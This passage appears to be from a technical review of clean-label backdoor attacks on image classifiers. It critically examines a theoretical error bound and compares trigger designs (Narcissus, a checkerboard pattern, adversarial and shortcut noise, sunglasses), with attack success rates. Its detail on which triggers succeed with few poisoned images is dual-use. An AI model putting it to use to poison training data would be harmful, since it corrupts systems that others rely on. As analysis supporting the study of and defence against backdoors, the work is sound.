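The definition of retained confidence refers to "the clean model", but a task can have many clean models. Yu and colleagues' theorem allows any network of a given width and depth, provided the same network also satisfies another of the theorem's conditions. Xiang and colleagues don't specify which network or which of the earlier attacks produced their published values, so nobody can repeat the measurement exactly.

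The choice of model may not matter much for ranking triggers. Yu and colleagues measured V_adv for twelve triggers on ResNet-18 and VGG16. Each trigger's two values differed by at most about a fifth, and the order from least to most disruptive was the same except that two pairs of neighbouring triggers swapped places. However, both networks learned from the same photographs, so this isn't evidence about models trained on different data.

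In work on generated images, it is hard to avoid comparing models trained on different data. When Xiang and colleagues measured how much each attack lowered ordinary accuracy, they compared attacks on the original photographs with a clean model trained only on those photographs, and attacks on augmented data with a clean model trained on the photographs plus four generated images for each. On their small version of CIFAR-10, the first clean model had 1,000 training images and the second had 5,000. If these two models were also used to compare retained confidence, a difference could come from either the models or the images being tested. Testing both kinds of image on both models would separate the two causes.

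Two models can also differ in calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Chiron and colleagues note that ordinary neural networks tend to be overconfident. The usual remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a number T before the model turns them into probabilities. Developers choose T using images kept out of training.

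Temperature scaling changes retained confidence without changing any classification. Suppose that in a two-class model, "airplane" leads by 4 points on an ordinary photograph and by 1 point after the trigger is added. The probabilities of "airplane" are 0.98 and 0.73, and with T = 2 they become 0.88 and 0.62. Retained confidence drops by 0.11, although the model is no easier to fool. Chiron and colleagues show that the guaranteed distance to the boundary also stays the same, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant shrink by the same factor. Comparing two models is therefore safer after calibrating both, although calibration that holds for ordinary images may not hold for triggered ones.

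The test images should be ones that the clean model did not train on. Models are usually more confident about their training images, partly because they have memorised them, and some of that confidence may remain when the trigger is added. If the test images are generated from photographs, those photographs also have to be kept out of training, since a generated image may closely resemble its source.

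Small differences require more images to measure reliably. If a trigger leaves half the images near 0.99 and the other half near 0.01, an average over 100 images has a standard error of about 0.05, so a difference of a few hundredths between two such averages could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 images, the standard error falls to about 0.015. Training the clean model several times would show how much of the remaining variation comes from training.

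### When the surrogate differs from the victim

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture has to measure retained confidence on a surrogate. If the attacker also used that surrogate to compute the perturbation, the measured confidence is likely to be too low, which would make the trigger look more disruptive than it is for the victim. This happens because the perturbation is tailored to the surrogate's weaknesses, and the victim may share only some of them.

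Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, tested how the success of Turner and colleagues' attack depends on the victim model's architecture. They computed the perturbations with a clean VGG-16, poisoned 8% of the CIFAR-10 training set (80% of the target class), and trained another VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 on the poisoned data. The attack success rate was 87% on the VGG-16 and 66% on the ResNet-18. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the perturbations, which depend on the model that produced them.

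This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment lacks a control. To rule out that ResNet-18 is harder to backdoor, they would have had to compute perturbations on a ResNet-18 too and test those on both victims. Their other results give some reason to doubt the explanation. On 100 classes of ImageNet, they ran WaNet, a dirty-label attack that warps the image slightly and needs no surrogate. Its success rate was 76% on VGG-16 and 41% on ResNet-18. On a set of face photographs, it was 72% and 29%. In those experiments, architecture alone made a bigger difference than the difference they attribute to surrogate mismatch.

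Other experiments found smaller or less regular losses. Yu and colleagues computed their triggers with a small network, VGG9, trained on half of the training images. On three larger victims of different designs, the attack success rate was between 90% and 93%. Part of their trigger is a simple pattern that doesn't rely on a network's weak spots, which may be why it carried over so well. Xiang and colleagues trained their trigger with a ResNet-18 surrogate and tried it on several victims:

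| Dataset (100 original images per class) | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG13 | ViT-Small-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 74% | 76% | 85% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 72% | 70% | 84% | 50% |
| CelebA (faces) | 98% | 76% | 91% | 98% |

Using a victim network that didn't match the surrogate usually lowered the success rate, by up to 24 points, but on ImageNet the attack succeeded more often against VGG13 than against the matching network. Results for text were similar. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* reports that surrogates and victims were largely interchangeable when both were transformers, the design behind most current language models. LSTMs, an older type of network, generally made poorer surrogates for transformer victims.

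None of these experiments measured retained confidence on both the surrogate and the victim's clean counterpart, so it isn't known how much the two values differ. An analyst who knows the victim's architecture can avoid the problem by training a clean model of that architecture and not using it to design the trigger. This is worth doing even for a trigger like that of Yang and colleagues, who calculated it from a formula without a surrogate. Such a trigger can't be tailored to the wrong network, but networks may still differ in how much confidence they retain when it is added to an input.

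## The error bound that links sensitivity to attack success

Xiang and colleagues take their explanation from a generalisation bound that Yu and colleagues published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The bound sets an upper limit on a model's error on new data, and this limit depends on how well the model fits its training data.

Bounds of this kind usually require the training images and the new images to be random draws from the same source, and a clean-label backdoor attack breaks that requirement. In the running example, the victim model trains on airplanes with the trigger and frogs without it, but the attacker cares about frogs with the trigger. A model could fit every training image perfectly and still classify a triggered frog as a frog. No bound can rule this out for every possible trigger, so Yu and colleagues looked for conditions under which a good fit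 to the poisoned airplanes carries over to triggered images of all classes.

They also prove a separate bound for ordinary images, which places no conditions on the trigger. Apart from terms that shrink as the dataset grows, the victim's error on new untriggered images is at most (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) times its error on the poisoned training set. This factor is about 4.2 when the attacker poisons a tenth of the target class (α = 0.1) and grows without limit as α approaches 1. The bound must loosen in this way because when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every image of a class, their model fitted the training set but misclassified ordinary images of that class.

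### The three conditions

The theorem for triggered images compares two networks of the same width and depth. One is the victim model f. The other, g, can be any network of that size, but Yu and colleagues interpret it as a clean model. As before, c is the target class, P(x) is the trigger for image x, and f_c and g_c are the probabilities that the two networks give to the target class. The difference between them is

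d(x) = f_c(x) − g_c(x)

If g is a clean model, d shows how much the poisoned training has raised the probability of "airplane" for a given input. The trigger has to meet three conditions:

1. Disruption: E[g_c(x + P(x))] ≤ ε, averaging over images of the target class.
2. Similarity: Pr(P(x) ∈ A, given that x is not in class c) ≤ λ · Pr(P(x) ∈ A, given that x is in class c), for every set A of possible triggers.
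3. Consistency: E|d(P(x)) − d(x + P(x))| ≤ τ, averaging over images of all classes.

The left side of the disruption condition is the retained confidence, so the condition holds for any ε at least that large. Xiang and colleagues choose the smallest such ε, which equals the retained confidence.

The similarity condition limits how much more common any trigger can be on other classes than on the target class. If every image gets the same trigger, λ is 1, its lowest possible value. Suppose instead that the target class is airplanes, and the attacker's method puts pattern A on 60% of them and pattern B on 40%, but uses each pattern on half of the other images. Pattern B is then 1.25 times as common on the other images as on airplanes, so λ is 1.25.

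Yu and colleagues advise making the triggers similar for images with different labels, but similarity is not enough to meet this condition, which depends on how often triggers occur rather than how alike they look. If one pattern appears only on frogs, no value of λ is large enough, even if a nearly identical pattern appears on airplanes. An attack that computes a separate adversarial perturbation for each image can easily fail the condition in this way. The trigger that Yu and colleagues designed can also fail it, since only part of that trigger is nearly the same from one image to the next.

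The consistency condition compares a triggered image with the trigger alone. Suppose that for a triggered frog, the victim gives "airplane" a probability of 0.90 and the clean model gives it 0.05, so the difference d is 0.85. For the trigger alone, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02, so d is 0.93. The mismatch for this frog is 0.08, and τ must be at least the average mismatch over all images. The mismatch is probably large for Yu and colleagues' faint trigger, since their victim model responded to it far more often on its own than on a photograph.

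### How the proof gets from airplanes to frogs

The proof is easiest to follow with a numerical example. CIFAR-10 has N = 50,000 training images. The target class, airplanes, makes up a tenth of the data (Yu and colleagues call this share η, so η = 0.1), and the attacker poisons a tenth of that class (α = 0.1), or 500 images. In this example, every image gets the same trigger (λ = 1), ε = 0.1, and τ = 0.02.

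The proof begins with how well the victim fits its training data. For each training image, the shortfall is 1 minus the probability that the victim gives the correct label. R is the average shortfall over the poisoned training set, here 0.001, so the total over 50,000 images is 50. In the worst case, all of it falls on the 500 poisoned airplanes, an average of 0.1 each. The proof doubles this to 0.2 because the theorem treats the number of airplanes in the training set as random and guarantees only that it is probably at least half the expected number.

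The proof next moves from the triggered airplanes the victim trained on to new ones, where the victim may do worse. It makes two allowances for this. One is for the flexibility of the network, measured by the Rademacher complexity, written Rad. Each round of the calculation assigns every image +1 or −1 by coin flip, multiplies each sign by a network's output for that image, and averages the products, using whichever network of the given size makes this average highest. Rad is the mean of these maximums over many rounds. It is close to zero if no network of that size can fit the random signs, and 0.5 if some network can fit them perfectly, with an output of 1 for every +1 and 0 for every −1.

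The other allowance, √(ln(2/δ)/(Nαη)), is for an unlucky draw of training images. Here δ is the risk of such a draw that we are willing to accept. With δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.086. If we set Rad to zero for now, the average shortfall on new triggered airplanes is at most 0.2 + 0.086 = 0.286, so the victim gives them an average probability of at least 0.714 for "airplane".

That alone doesn't show that the victim uses the trigger, because it might just recognise the wings. The proof uses ε only here, to bound the average probability that the clean model gives the same triggered airplanes. With ε = 0.1, that average is at most 0.1, so d averages at least 0.614, and that much of the victim's confidence must come from some difference between the two models. If ε were 0.9, the average of d could be zero or slightly negative, and there would be nothing to carry over to other classes.

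The consistency condition then lets us bound d for the trigger alone, without the photograph. The average mismatch over all images is at most 0.02. Airplanes are a tenth of the images, so even if all the mismatch falls on them, their average mismatch is at most 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. For the bare triggers that belong to airplanes, d therefore averages at least 0.614 − 0.2 = 0.414.

Now that the photographs are out of the calculation, the similarity condition extends the result from airplanes to the other classes. Since λ is 1, the triggers for frogs and ships follow the same distribution as those for airplanes, so d averages at least 0.414 for them too. A larger λ would weaken this result, because the average of d is at most 0.586 below 1 for the airplane triggers but could be as much as 0.586λ below 1 for the others.

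To put the photographs back, the proof uses the consistency condition again, this time for images of all classes, so it subtracts only 0.02. That leaves an average d of at least 0.394. Since d is the victim's probability minus the clean model's, which can't be negative, the victim gives "airplane" an average probability of at least 0.394 on triggered images, including those of frogs and ships.

The last step turns probabilities into classifications. If the victim assigns an image to another class, its probability for "airplane" can't be above one half, so the shortfall for that image is at least 0.5. The share of such images is therefore at most twice the average shortfall. The average shortfall here is at most 0.606, so the bound on the share is 1.21.

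### The explicit bound

Written out in full, the bound is

attack error ≤ 2[λ(2R/(αη) + 2Rad + √(ln(2/δ)/(Nαη)) + τ/η + ε) + τ + (λ − 1)η]

The attack error is the share of triggered test images, from every class, that the victim does not assign to the target class. It equals 1 minus the ASR, if the ASR also counts images of the target class. The bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ minus a small term that shrinks with N, which in the example makes 94.9%. (The final term, (λ − 1)η, comes from rounding up in the proof, and a slightly more careful calculation removes it.)

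Yu and colleagues state their main theorem more compactly. They use the ordinary training loss −log p in place of the shortfall 1 − p, which is never larger, and they leave out the constants. In that version ε and τ stand side by side as if they counted equally. The constants show that they don't:

| Source of error | Term | Contribution in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect fit to the training data | 4λR/(αη) | 0.40 |
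| Flexibility of the network | 4λRad | 0, by assumption |
| Unlucky draw of training images | 2λ√(ln(2/δ)/(Nαη)) | 0.17 |
| Inconsistent response to the trigger | 2λτ/η + 2τ | 0.44 |
| Clean model's retained confidence | 2λε | 0.20 |
| Different triggers on different classes | 2(λ − 1)η | 0 |
| Total | | 1.21 |

An error rate can never exceed 1, so a bound of 1.21 gives no information about how well the attack works. Lowering the retained confidence wouldn't help much. Even if the trigger left the clean model with no confidence in the true class (ε = 0), the bound would still be 1.01.

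In this example ε has a weight of 2 and τ a weight of 22, so a change of 0.01 in τ moves the bound as much as a change of 0.11 in ε. The weights differ because the disruption condition averages over only the target class, while the consistency condition averages over all images, and the bound must hold even if the whole mismatch falls on one class in ten. With a hundred classes of equal size, the weight of τ would rise to 202 and that of ε would stay at 2.

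R has the largest weight, 400, so the bound is small only if the victim is confident about the poisoned images as well as correct. If the victim gave each of the 500 poisoned airplanes a probability of 0.51 for "airplane", it would probably classify all of them correctly. But the probabilities would fall short of 1 by a total of 245, so R would be at least 0.0049 and would add at least 1.96 to the bound. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it reasonable, because the victim has to learn the poisoned data very well for the trigger to work on other images.

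The example also shows how much the final doubling weakens the guarantee. Before that step, the proof guarantees an average probability of at least 0.394 for "airplane" across all triggered images, far above what a clean model would normally give frogs and ships. But a victim model that gives every triggered frog 0.40 for "airplane" and 0.60 for "frog" meets that guarantee and still classifies them all as frogs.

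Some of the looseness is easy to remove. The number of airplanes in CIFAR-10 is known, so the bound need not allow for only half as many as expected. An analyst could also measure the mismatch on airplanes separately. If it were also 0.02, the two changes together would lower the bound to about 0.6, guaranteeing an ASR of at least 40%. The bound would then depend noticeably on retained confidence, since raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 would bring it back to about 1.

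Setting Rad to zero is much harder to justify. In the explicit bound, Rad refers to samples of Nαη/2 images, only 250 in the example. If some network of the victim's size can match any sequence of 250 coin flips, which is a modest demand on a modern image classifier, Rad is 0.5 and adds 2 to the bound. Yu and colleagues prove that Rad approaches zero as the dataset grows, if the size of the network's weights is limited. Their estimate is proportional to WD/√N, multiplied by a logarithm, where W is the network's width and D its depth. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images, is far too small for this estimate to be close to zero, since WD/√N is about 40 for a network 500 units wide and 18 layers deep.

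### Why the clean model is in the theorem

Since g can be any network of the right size, it doesn't have to be a clean model. It could give "airplane" a probability of practically zero for every input. Then ε is practically zero too, however confident the clean model is. The consistency condition now constrains only the victim, which must give "airplane" about the same probability for a bare trigger as for a triggered image.

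A fully successful attack passes this test, because the victim is almost certain of "airplane" in both cases. The theorem therefore does not require the clean model's retained confidence to be low for a backdoor to succeed. With enough data and a small Rad, it could even guarantee success when that confidence is high.

However, this choice makes the theorem almost circular. To know that the victim model responds to a triggered frog as it does to a bare trigger, an analyst would already have to know that the trigger outweighs the frog. The condition can also be hard to meet. Even at the larger budget of 16/255, the share of triggered photographs that Yu and colleagues' victim model assigned to the target class was 7 percentage points lower than the share of bare triggers. If its average probabilities differed by as much, τ would be at least 0.07 and would add about 1.5 to the bound, even though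 the attack worked very well.

Using a clean model as g gives an independent reason to expect consistency. Suppose the victim fits the poisoned training set and the clean model fits the original one, both with high confidence. The two models agree on unpoisoned images, so d is close to 0. If the trigger disrupts the clean model enough, only the victim is confident on poisoned airplanes, so d is close to 1. Within the training set, d therefore detects the trigger. If it does so by a simple feature of the pattern, it should respond similarly whether the pattern is on an airplane, on a frog or by itself.

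The argument depends on disruption. Yu and colleagues point out that the victim could satisfy the consistency condition trivially by being identical to the clean model, since d would be zero everywhere. But it would then fit the poisoned images badly. With ε = 0.1, each of the 500 poisoned airplanes would have an average shortfall of about 0.9, R would be about 0.009, and the bound would be 3.2 higher than in the example. So when retained confidence is low, a victim that fits its training data must differ from the clean model.

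In explaining the proof, Yu and colleagues describe this as separating two tasks. If the trigger disrupts the original features of the poisoned images, the clean images no longer help the network classify them, and it has to learn from the poisoned part of the data. The researchers expect the network to learn the trigger there, because research on other kinds of poisoning suggests that networks learn simple features first.

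To make "simple" precise, they define a shortcut. Take the poisoned and the unpoisoned training images as two groups, and remove the trigger for a moment. If no linear function of the pixel values can separate the groups, but one can after the trigger is put back, the trigger is a shortcut. (A linear function multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results.) Yu and colleagues then prove that, under further assumptions, a shortcut makes τ small:

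τ ≤ 2[1 − s + (s + 4L)k + (2 + 4s)ε] + (complexity terms) + 16√(ln(1/δ)/(Nα))

Here k is the largest distance between the triggers of any two images, L limits how fast the networks' outputs can change, and s describes how reliably d picks up a shortcut. In the ideal case, the trigger is identical on all images, so k = 0, and s = 1. The first part then shrinks to 12ε, so retained confidence affects the final bound a second time, through τ. This result also requires a stronger form of disruption, in which the clean model assigns the correct class a probability below ε on every triggered image of every class.

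For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the formula gives a bound on τ far above the 0.02 used in the worked example. The last term alone is 0.39, and reducing it to 0.02 at the same poison rate would take about 19 million training images. With ε = 0.1, the first part adds 1.2. The true τ may be far smaller than this bound, but an analyst would have to measure it on a trained victim model.

The proof also assumes that d belongs to a family of functions that respond to shortcuts in a regular way. Yu and colleagues show that linear functions with weights of a fixed overall size have this property, as do functions that apply an increasing function to the output of such a linear function. But they don't show it for the difference between two deep networks, such as the image classifiers in the experiments. The argument that d acts as a simple trigger detector is plausible, but it remains an assumption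 for these models.

### A looser bound and a larger error

Xiang and colleagues replace ε in the bound with retained confidence and correctly observe that a higher value loosens the bound. If nothing else changes, raising retained confidence by 0.1 raises the bound by 0.2λ. They then use the looser bound to explain why attacks succeed less often on generated images, but a looser bound doesn't imply a lower success rate.

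An upper bound guarantees that the error is no larger than a certain value. A higher bound is a weaker guarantee, but an attack with a higher bound can still have a lower error. For example, an attack with a bound of 0.3 could have an error of 0.25, while an attack with a bound of 0.6 could have an error of 0.05. If both bounds are above 1, neither guarantees anything, and the difference between them carries no information about the error.

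The bound can be far higher than the actual error. Yang and colleagues' attack used only 20 poisoned images, so α was 0.004. With the other numbers from the worked example unchanged, the bound is about 11.5, almost ten times as high as with 500 poisoned images, yet the attack failed on only about 4% of triggered images.

High retained confidence can even occur with an error close to zero. For example, the trigger that makes even a clean model classify almost every image as an airplane has a retained confidence of 0.95. If g is the clean model, the bound is at least 1.9, yet the attack succeeds on nearly every image and would do so without any poisoned training. High retained confidence therefore does not guarantee that an attack fails.

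Explaining why an attack fails would require a lower bound on the attack error that rises with retained confidence, which neither Yu and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues prove. Such a bound would have to exclude triggers that already work on a clean model and allow for victims that learn a distinctive trigger early in training. The existing bound does not account for the training process, a limitation Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so it applies equally to any two victims with the same R, however they came to fit the data.

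The theorem does allow one inference from a failed attack. If a victim fits its training data well and the attack still fails on 90% of triggered images, the expression in square brackets must be at least 0.45, so at least one of its terms is large. The large term could be ε, τ, λ or the complexity of the network. Attributing the failure to ε would require showing that none of the others could explain it, and the complexity term alone could, since Rad may be as high as 0.5.

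The bound thus gives a reason to expect that disruptive triggers work better, as long as the trigger also acts consistently and is similar across classes. Yu and colleagues tested this expectation by comparing triggers that disrupt a clean model to different degrees.

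## Do triggers that disrupt the model more succeed more often?

To find out, Yu and colleagues kept the photographs the same and changed the trigger. They poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 airplanes, a tenth of the class, with one of twelve triggers at a time, and trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 on the result. They made the triggers in six ways:

- Random noise makes each pixel lighter or darker at random, with the same pattern on every image.
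- Black pixels replace 200 or 300 of the image's 1,024 pixels, in the same places on every image.
- A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a surrogate misclassify as many different images as possible.
- Adversarial noise is a separate adversarial perturbation for each image.
- Shortcut noise has the opposite aim. It lowers a small network's loss, so that the network can recognise triggered images by the noise alone.
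- The combined trigger, their own design, has adversarial noise over most of the image and shortcut noise in the rest.

They measured disruption with V_adv, the clean model's average loss on triggered images of all classes. To measure how well each trigger works as a shortcut, they trained a two-layer network to tell triggered images from untriggered ones. V_sc is the sum of that network's average losses on the two groups. Guessing gives a V_sc of 1.39, and a value near zero means the trigger is very easy to detect. The V_adv values in the table are for ResNet-18.

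| Trigger | Budget | V_adv | V_sc | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut noise | 16/255 | 1.19 | 0.0001 | 30% | 33% |
| Random noise | 16/255 | 2.40 | 0.014 | 12% | 16% |
| Universal perturbation | 16/255 | 2.92 | 0.002 | 51% | 63% |
| Combined trigger | 16/255 | 6.53 | 0.001 | 93% | 91% |
| Adversarial noise | 16/255 | 8.92 | 1.27 | 22% | 44% |
| Shortcut noise | 32/255 | 4.22 | 0.00001 | 93% | 91% |
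| Random noise | 32/255 | 6.28 | 0.0001 | 99% | 98% |
| Combined trigger | 32/255 | 14.65 | 0.0001 | 99% | 99% |
| Universal perturbation | 32/255 | 15.45 | 0.0001 | 92% | 93% |
| Adversarial noise | 32/255 | 16.38 | 0.35 | 80% | 84% |
| Black pixels | 200 pixels | 3.87 | 0.004 | 59% | 76% |
| Black pixels | 300 pixels | 6.33 | 0.003 | 94% | 92% |

At 16/255, adversarial noise disrupted the clean model most, but its ASR on ResNet-18 was 22%, not far above the floor of about 10%. Its V_sc of 1.27 is barely better than guessing. Each image has its own pattern, so the airplanes have little in common for the model to learn. Shortcut noise is very easy to detect but hardly disturbs the clean model. The combined trigger does well on both measures, and its ASR was 93%.

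The best evidence that disruption helps comes from comparing the combined trigger with shortcut noise. Both are easy to detect, but the combined trigger is far more disruptive and succeeded three times as often. However, the disruption may have helped either by making airplanes harder to recognise in training or by hiding the features of frogs at test time. Only the training effect supports Xiang and colleagues' explanation. Turner and colleagues' experiments are clearer because only the training images were adversarially perturbed, and the ASR still rose.

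### How strong is the correlation?

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The published figures give these rank correlations between V_adv and ASR:

| Triggers | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| The five at 16/255 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The five at 32/255 | −0.67 | −0.30 |

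The correlation of 0.43 is weak evidence, because twelve unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in six. V_sc predicts attack success about as well as V_adv, with a correlation of roughly −0.55 on both networks. The correlation is negative because a low V_sc means a good shortcut.

The perturbation budget also distorts the comparison. Doubling it raised both V_adv and ASR for all five kinds of trigger that Yu and colleagues tested at both budgets. A stronger pattern disturbs the clean model more, but it is also easier to learn and more likely to outweigh the features of a frog in a test image. For random noise, doubling the budget raised V_adv from 2.40 to 6.28, cut V_sc from 0.014 to 0.0001 and raised the ASR from 12% to 99%. The experiment can't show which of these changes made the attack more successful. Even if disruption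 had no effect on ASR, mixing the two budgets would tend to produce a positive correlation between V_adv and ASR.

Comparing triggers within a single budget avoids this problem but leaves only five triggers to compare. At 32/255, every ASR is at least 80%, so ASR has little room to vary with disruption. The negative correlation at this budget is largely due to adversarial noise, which has the highest V_adv and the lowest ASR.

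Leaving out adversarial noise at both budgets raises the correlation over the remaining ten triggers to 0.73 on ResNet-18 and 0.87 on VGG16. This fits the theorem, in which disruption helps only if the victim also responds consistently to the trigger. But adversarial noise was excluded after the results were known, and differences in budget still account for much of the correlation.

The pattern also appears on VGG16, so it isn't limited to one network, but this is not an independent test because the triggers and photographs are the same. The largest difference between the networks is for adversarial noise at 16/255, which succeeded twice as often on VGG16. The surrogate that produced this noise was a smaller VGG network, so the noise may have suited VGG16 better.

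Retained confidence might also rank these triggers differently. All but one of them have a V_adv above 2.3, the loss when a model assigns equal probability to each of ten classes. When V_adv rises from 6 to 15, the clean model may only be growing more certain of its wrong answers, with its average probability for the true class already close to zero at 6.

The comparison also doesn't include each trigger's ASR on a clean model. A universal perturbation might make a clean model assign many kinds of image to the same wrong class. If that class were "airplane", some of the reported successes would have occurred without poisoning.

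### Narcissus, a trigger that resembles the target class

Narcissus is a harder case for the disruption explanation, because its designers were aiming for the opposite. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, argue that earlier clean-label attacks needed many poisoned images because their triggers were arbitrary patterns with no connection to the target class. They instead look for a pattern δ that makes a surrogate more confident in the correct class:

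minimise the sum of L(x + δ) over target-class images x, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is the same search used to find an adversarial perturbation, except that it minimises the loss instead of maximising it and finds one pattern for all images. If the target class is "bird", the pattern strengthens the features the surrogate uses to recognise birds. The attacker needs some bird photographs and some unrelated pictures, but nothing from the other classes in the victim's training set.

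Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, and PubFig, which has photographs of celebrities. They compared it with Turner and colleagues' attack, poisoning the same number of images for both. They calculated ASR only on test images from outside the target class.

| Dataset | Target class | Poisoned images | Narcissus | Turner and colleagues' attack |
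|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Bird | 25 | 97% | 3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Bullfrog | 50 | 86% | 2% |
| PubFig | One celebrity | 3 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

If the trigger affects a clean model the same way it affects the surrogate, a triggered bird should look at least as much like a bird as before. The clean CIFAR-10 model classified 94% of ordinary birds correctly, so retained confidence would probably be around 0.9 or higher. At 0.9, the retained-confidence term alone would add 1.8 to the error bound, and the bound would then guarantee nothing. The theorem could still cover the attack if a different comparison network replaced the clean model, but this would require assuming most of what the theorem is meant to prove.

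Zeng and colleagues tested nine combinations of surrogate and victim architecture, and the ASR was between 82% and 100%. They attribute this to the trigger's direction, which points towards the inside of the target class and so depends little on where a particular network's decision boundaries lie. It therefore seems unlikely that the trigger suits only the surrogate and disrupts other networks by accident, which is one way the disruption explanation could still hold. Measuring retained confidence on a clean model would settle the question.

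A better explanation is that Narcissus gets much of its success from a stronger trigger at test time. Zeng and colleagues limited the trigger to 16/255 in training and tripled it for testing. As a simplified example, suppose that "frog" scores 6 points higher than "bird" on a frog photograph, and that the training-strength trigger adds 1 point to "bird" in a clean model. Tripling the trigger adds 3 points, which is too few to change the prediction. If poisoned training raises the trigger's effect from 1 point to 3, the tripled version adds 9 and the model returns "bird". A small amount of learning can therefore greatly raise the ASR, even if high retained confidence slows that learning.

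The attack does much worse when the trigger has the same strength in training and testing. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Yu and colleagues measured an ASR of 16% on ResNet-18 at 8/255, 50% at 16/255 and 92% at 32/255. On a 100-class version of Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR was 2% at 16/255. Yang and colleagues poisoned only 20 CIFAR-10 images at 10/255 and measured an ASR of 0.5%, which rose to 1% when they made the test trigger 1.5 times as strong.

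These results make Narcissus a weaker counterexample, but still a counterexample. Its ASR of 50% at equal strength is well above the 10% floor, even though the trigger should make airplanes easier to recognise. Its ASR was also more than twice that of adversarial noise at the same budget, although adversarial noise is the most disruptive trigger in the twelve-trigger comparison.

### Checkerboard, a pattern made without a model

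Yang and colleagues used neither a model nor any images to design their trigger, a fixed checkerboard of slightly lighter and darker pixels. The numbers of poisoned images were small except on ImageNet:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of target class (α) | ASR | ASR of clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 96% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 96% | 0.1% |
| CelebA faces, 8 classes | 20 | 0.04% | 100% | 0.01% |
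| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 | 40% | 84% | 0.01% |

The ASR on CIFAR-10 was similar for other target classes and averaged 93% over all ten. It was lower for two transformer networks, at 36% and 50%. Those networks were also worse at classifying ordinary images, and Yang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 was too small for them to learn either task well.

The design starts from how photographs vary. Suppose that a trigger moves an image by 2 units in some direction. If photographs typically differ by 10 units in that direction, the change is unremarkable. If they differ by only 0.5, the same change is four times the normal variation. For a pattern δ with strength s, Yang and colleagues express this as

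separability = (s²/2) · δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the pixel values of photographs vary together. The inverse Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions with little natural variation. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that alternates from each pixel to the next stands out. Under a simple model of this similarity, they prove that the checkerboard maximises the formula.

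They also compared eight patterns on ResNet-18, with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 10/255 for each:

| Pattern | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random noise in colour | 0.6% |
| Random light and dark pixels | 4% |
| Best pattern calculated from the photographs, with colour | 10% |
| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 34% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58% |
| Vertical stripes | 84% |
| Best pattern calculated from the photographs, brightness only | 93% |
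| Checkerboard of single pixels | 96% |

Because the budget is the same throughout, this comparison avoids the main problem with the twelve-trigger test. A random pattern of light and dark pixels changes every pixel by as much as the checkerboard does, so the arrangement alone accounts for the difference between 4% and 96%.

The formula doesn't fully explain the ranking. Allowing colour gives the search more patterns to choose from, so its result should score at least as well as the brightness-only pattern, but its ASR was 10%, compared with 93% for brightness only. Yang and colleagues had restricted their design to brightness because they expected rare colour combinations to be a less reliable cue for image networks. The experiment supports that choice and shows that a pattern can be statistically unusual without being easy for a network to learn.

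It isn't clear how much the checkerboard disrupts a clean model. While testing a defence, Yang and colleagues found that the victim's losses were similar or higher on poisoned images than on clean ones. The triggered images were evidently not unusually easy for the victim, so the checkerboard may cause some disruption. Measuring retained confidence for all eight patterns would show whether they rank in the same order as they do by ASR.

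In the same setting, the combined trigger of Yu and colleagues succeeded only 10% of the time, even though the attackers' surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. That trigger had succeeded 93% of the time with 500 images and a larger budget. A trigger that is both disruptive and easy to detect may be enough when there are many poisoned images, but with 20 it was not a substitute for a distinctive pattern.

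### When the model already favours the target

A trigger can also succeed because it resembles something already in the target class. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) used sunglasses as a trigger for a face-recognition model that identifies ten volunteers. Their plain attack adds correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing sunglasses to the training set. It succeeds if the model then mistakes a particular other person in sunglasses for the target.

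In one of the five pairs that Dao and colleagues tested, the model made this mistake 26% of the time before they had added any sunglasses photographs. They think the target's ordinary eyeglasses caused this, because they resembled the sunglasses in shape and texture. Removing the training photographs that most resembled the trigger drastically reduced the attack success rate.

For this pair, poisoning 5% of the target's photographs gave an average ASR of 35%, only 9 percentage points above the baseline. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 19 points, so this increase could be due to chance. Poisoning 10% had a clear effect, raising the ASR to 82%.

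In the other four pairs, the plain attack had an ASR of 0% at both poison rates. Sunglasses hide the eyes, which Dao and colleagues describe as important for face recognition, so the trigger probably disrupted recognition of every target to some extent. Yet the plain attack worked only where the trigger already looked like part of the target. This fits the reasoning behind Narcissus better than the disruption explanation, although five pairs of volunteers are a small sample and nobody measured the clean model's confidence.

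*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) gives a way to separate a model's existing preferences from the effect of poisoning. The researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset, so the number of poisoned images varied from model to model. They define a trigger's strength as the rate at which a model's output changes as the number of training images with that trigger grows. This rate was consistently positive for the poisoned images. An existing preference for the target raises the output before any poisoned images are added but doesn't necessarily change the rate, so the sunglasses pair could start with a high ASR and still show little effect from a few added photographs.

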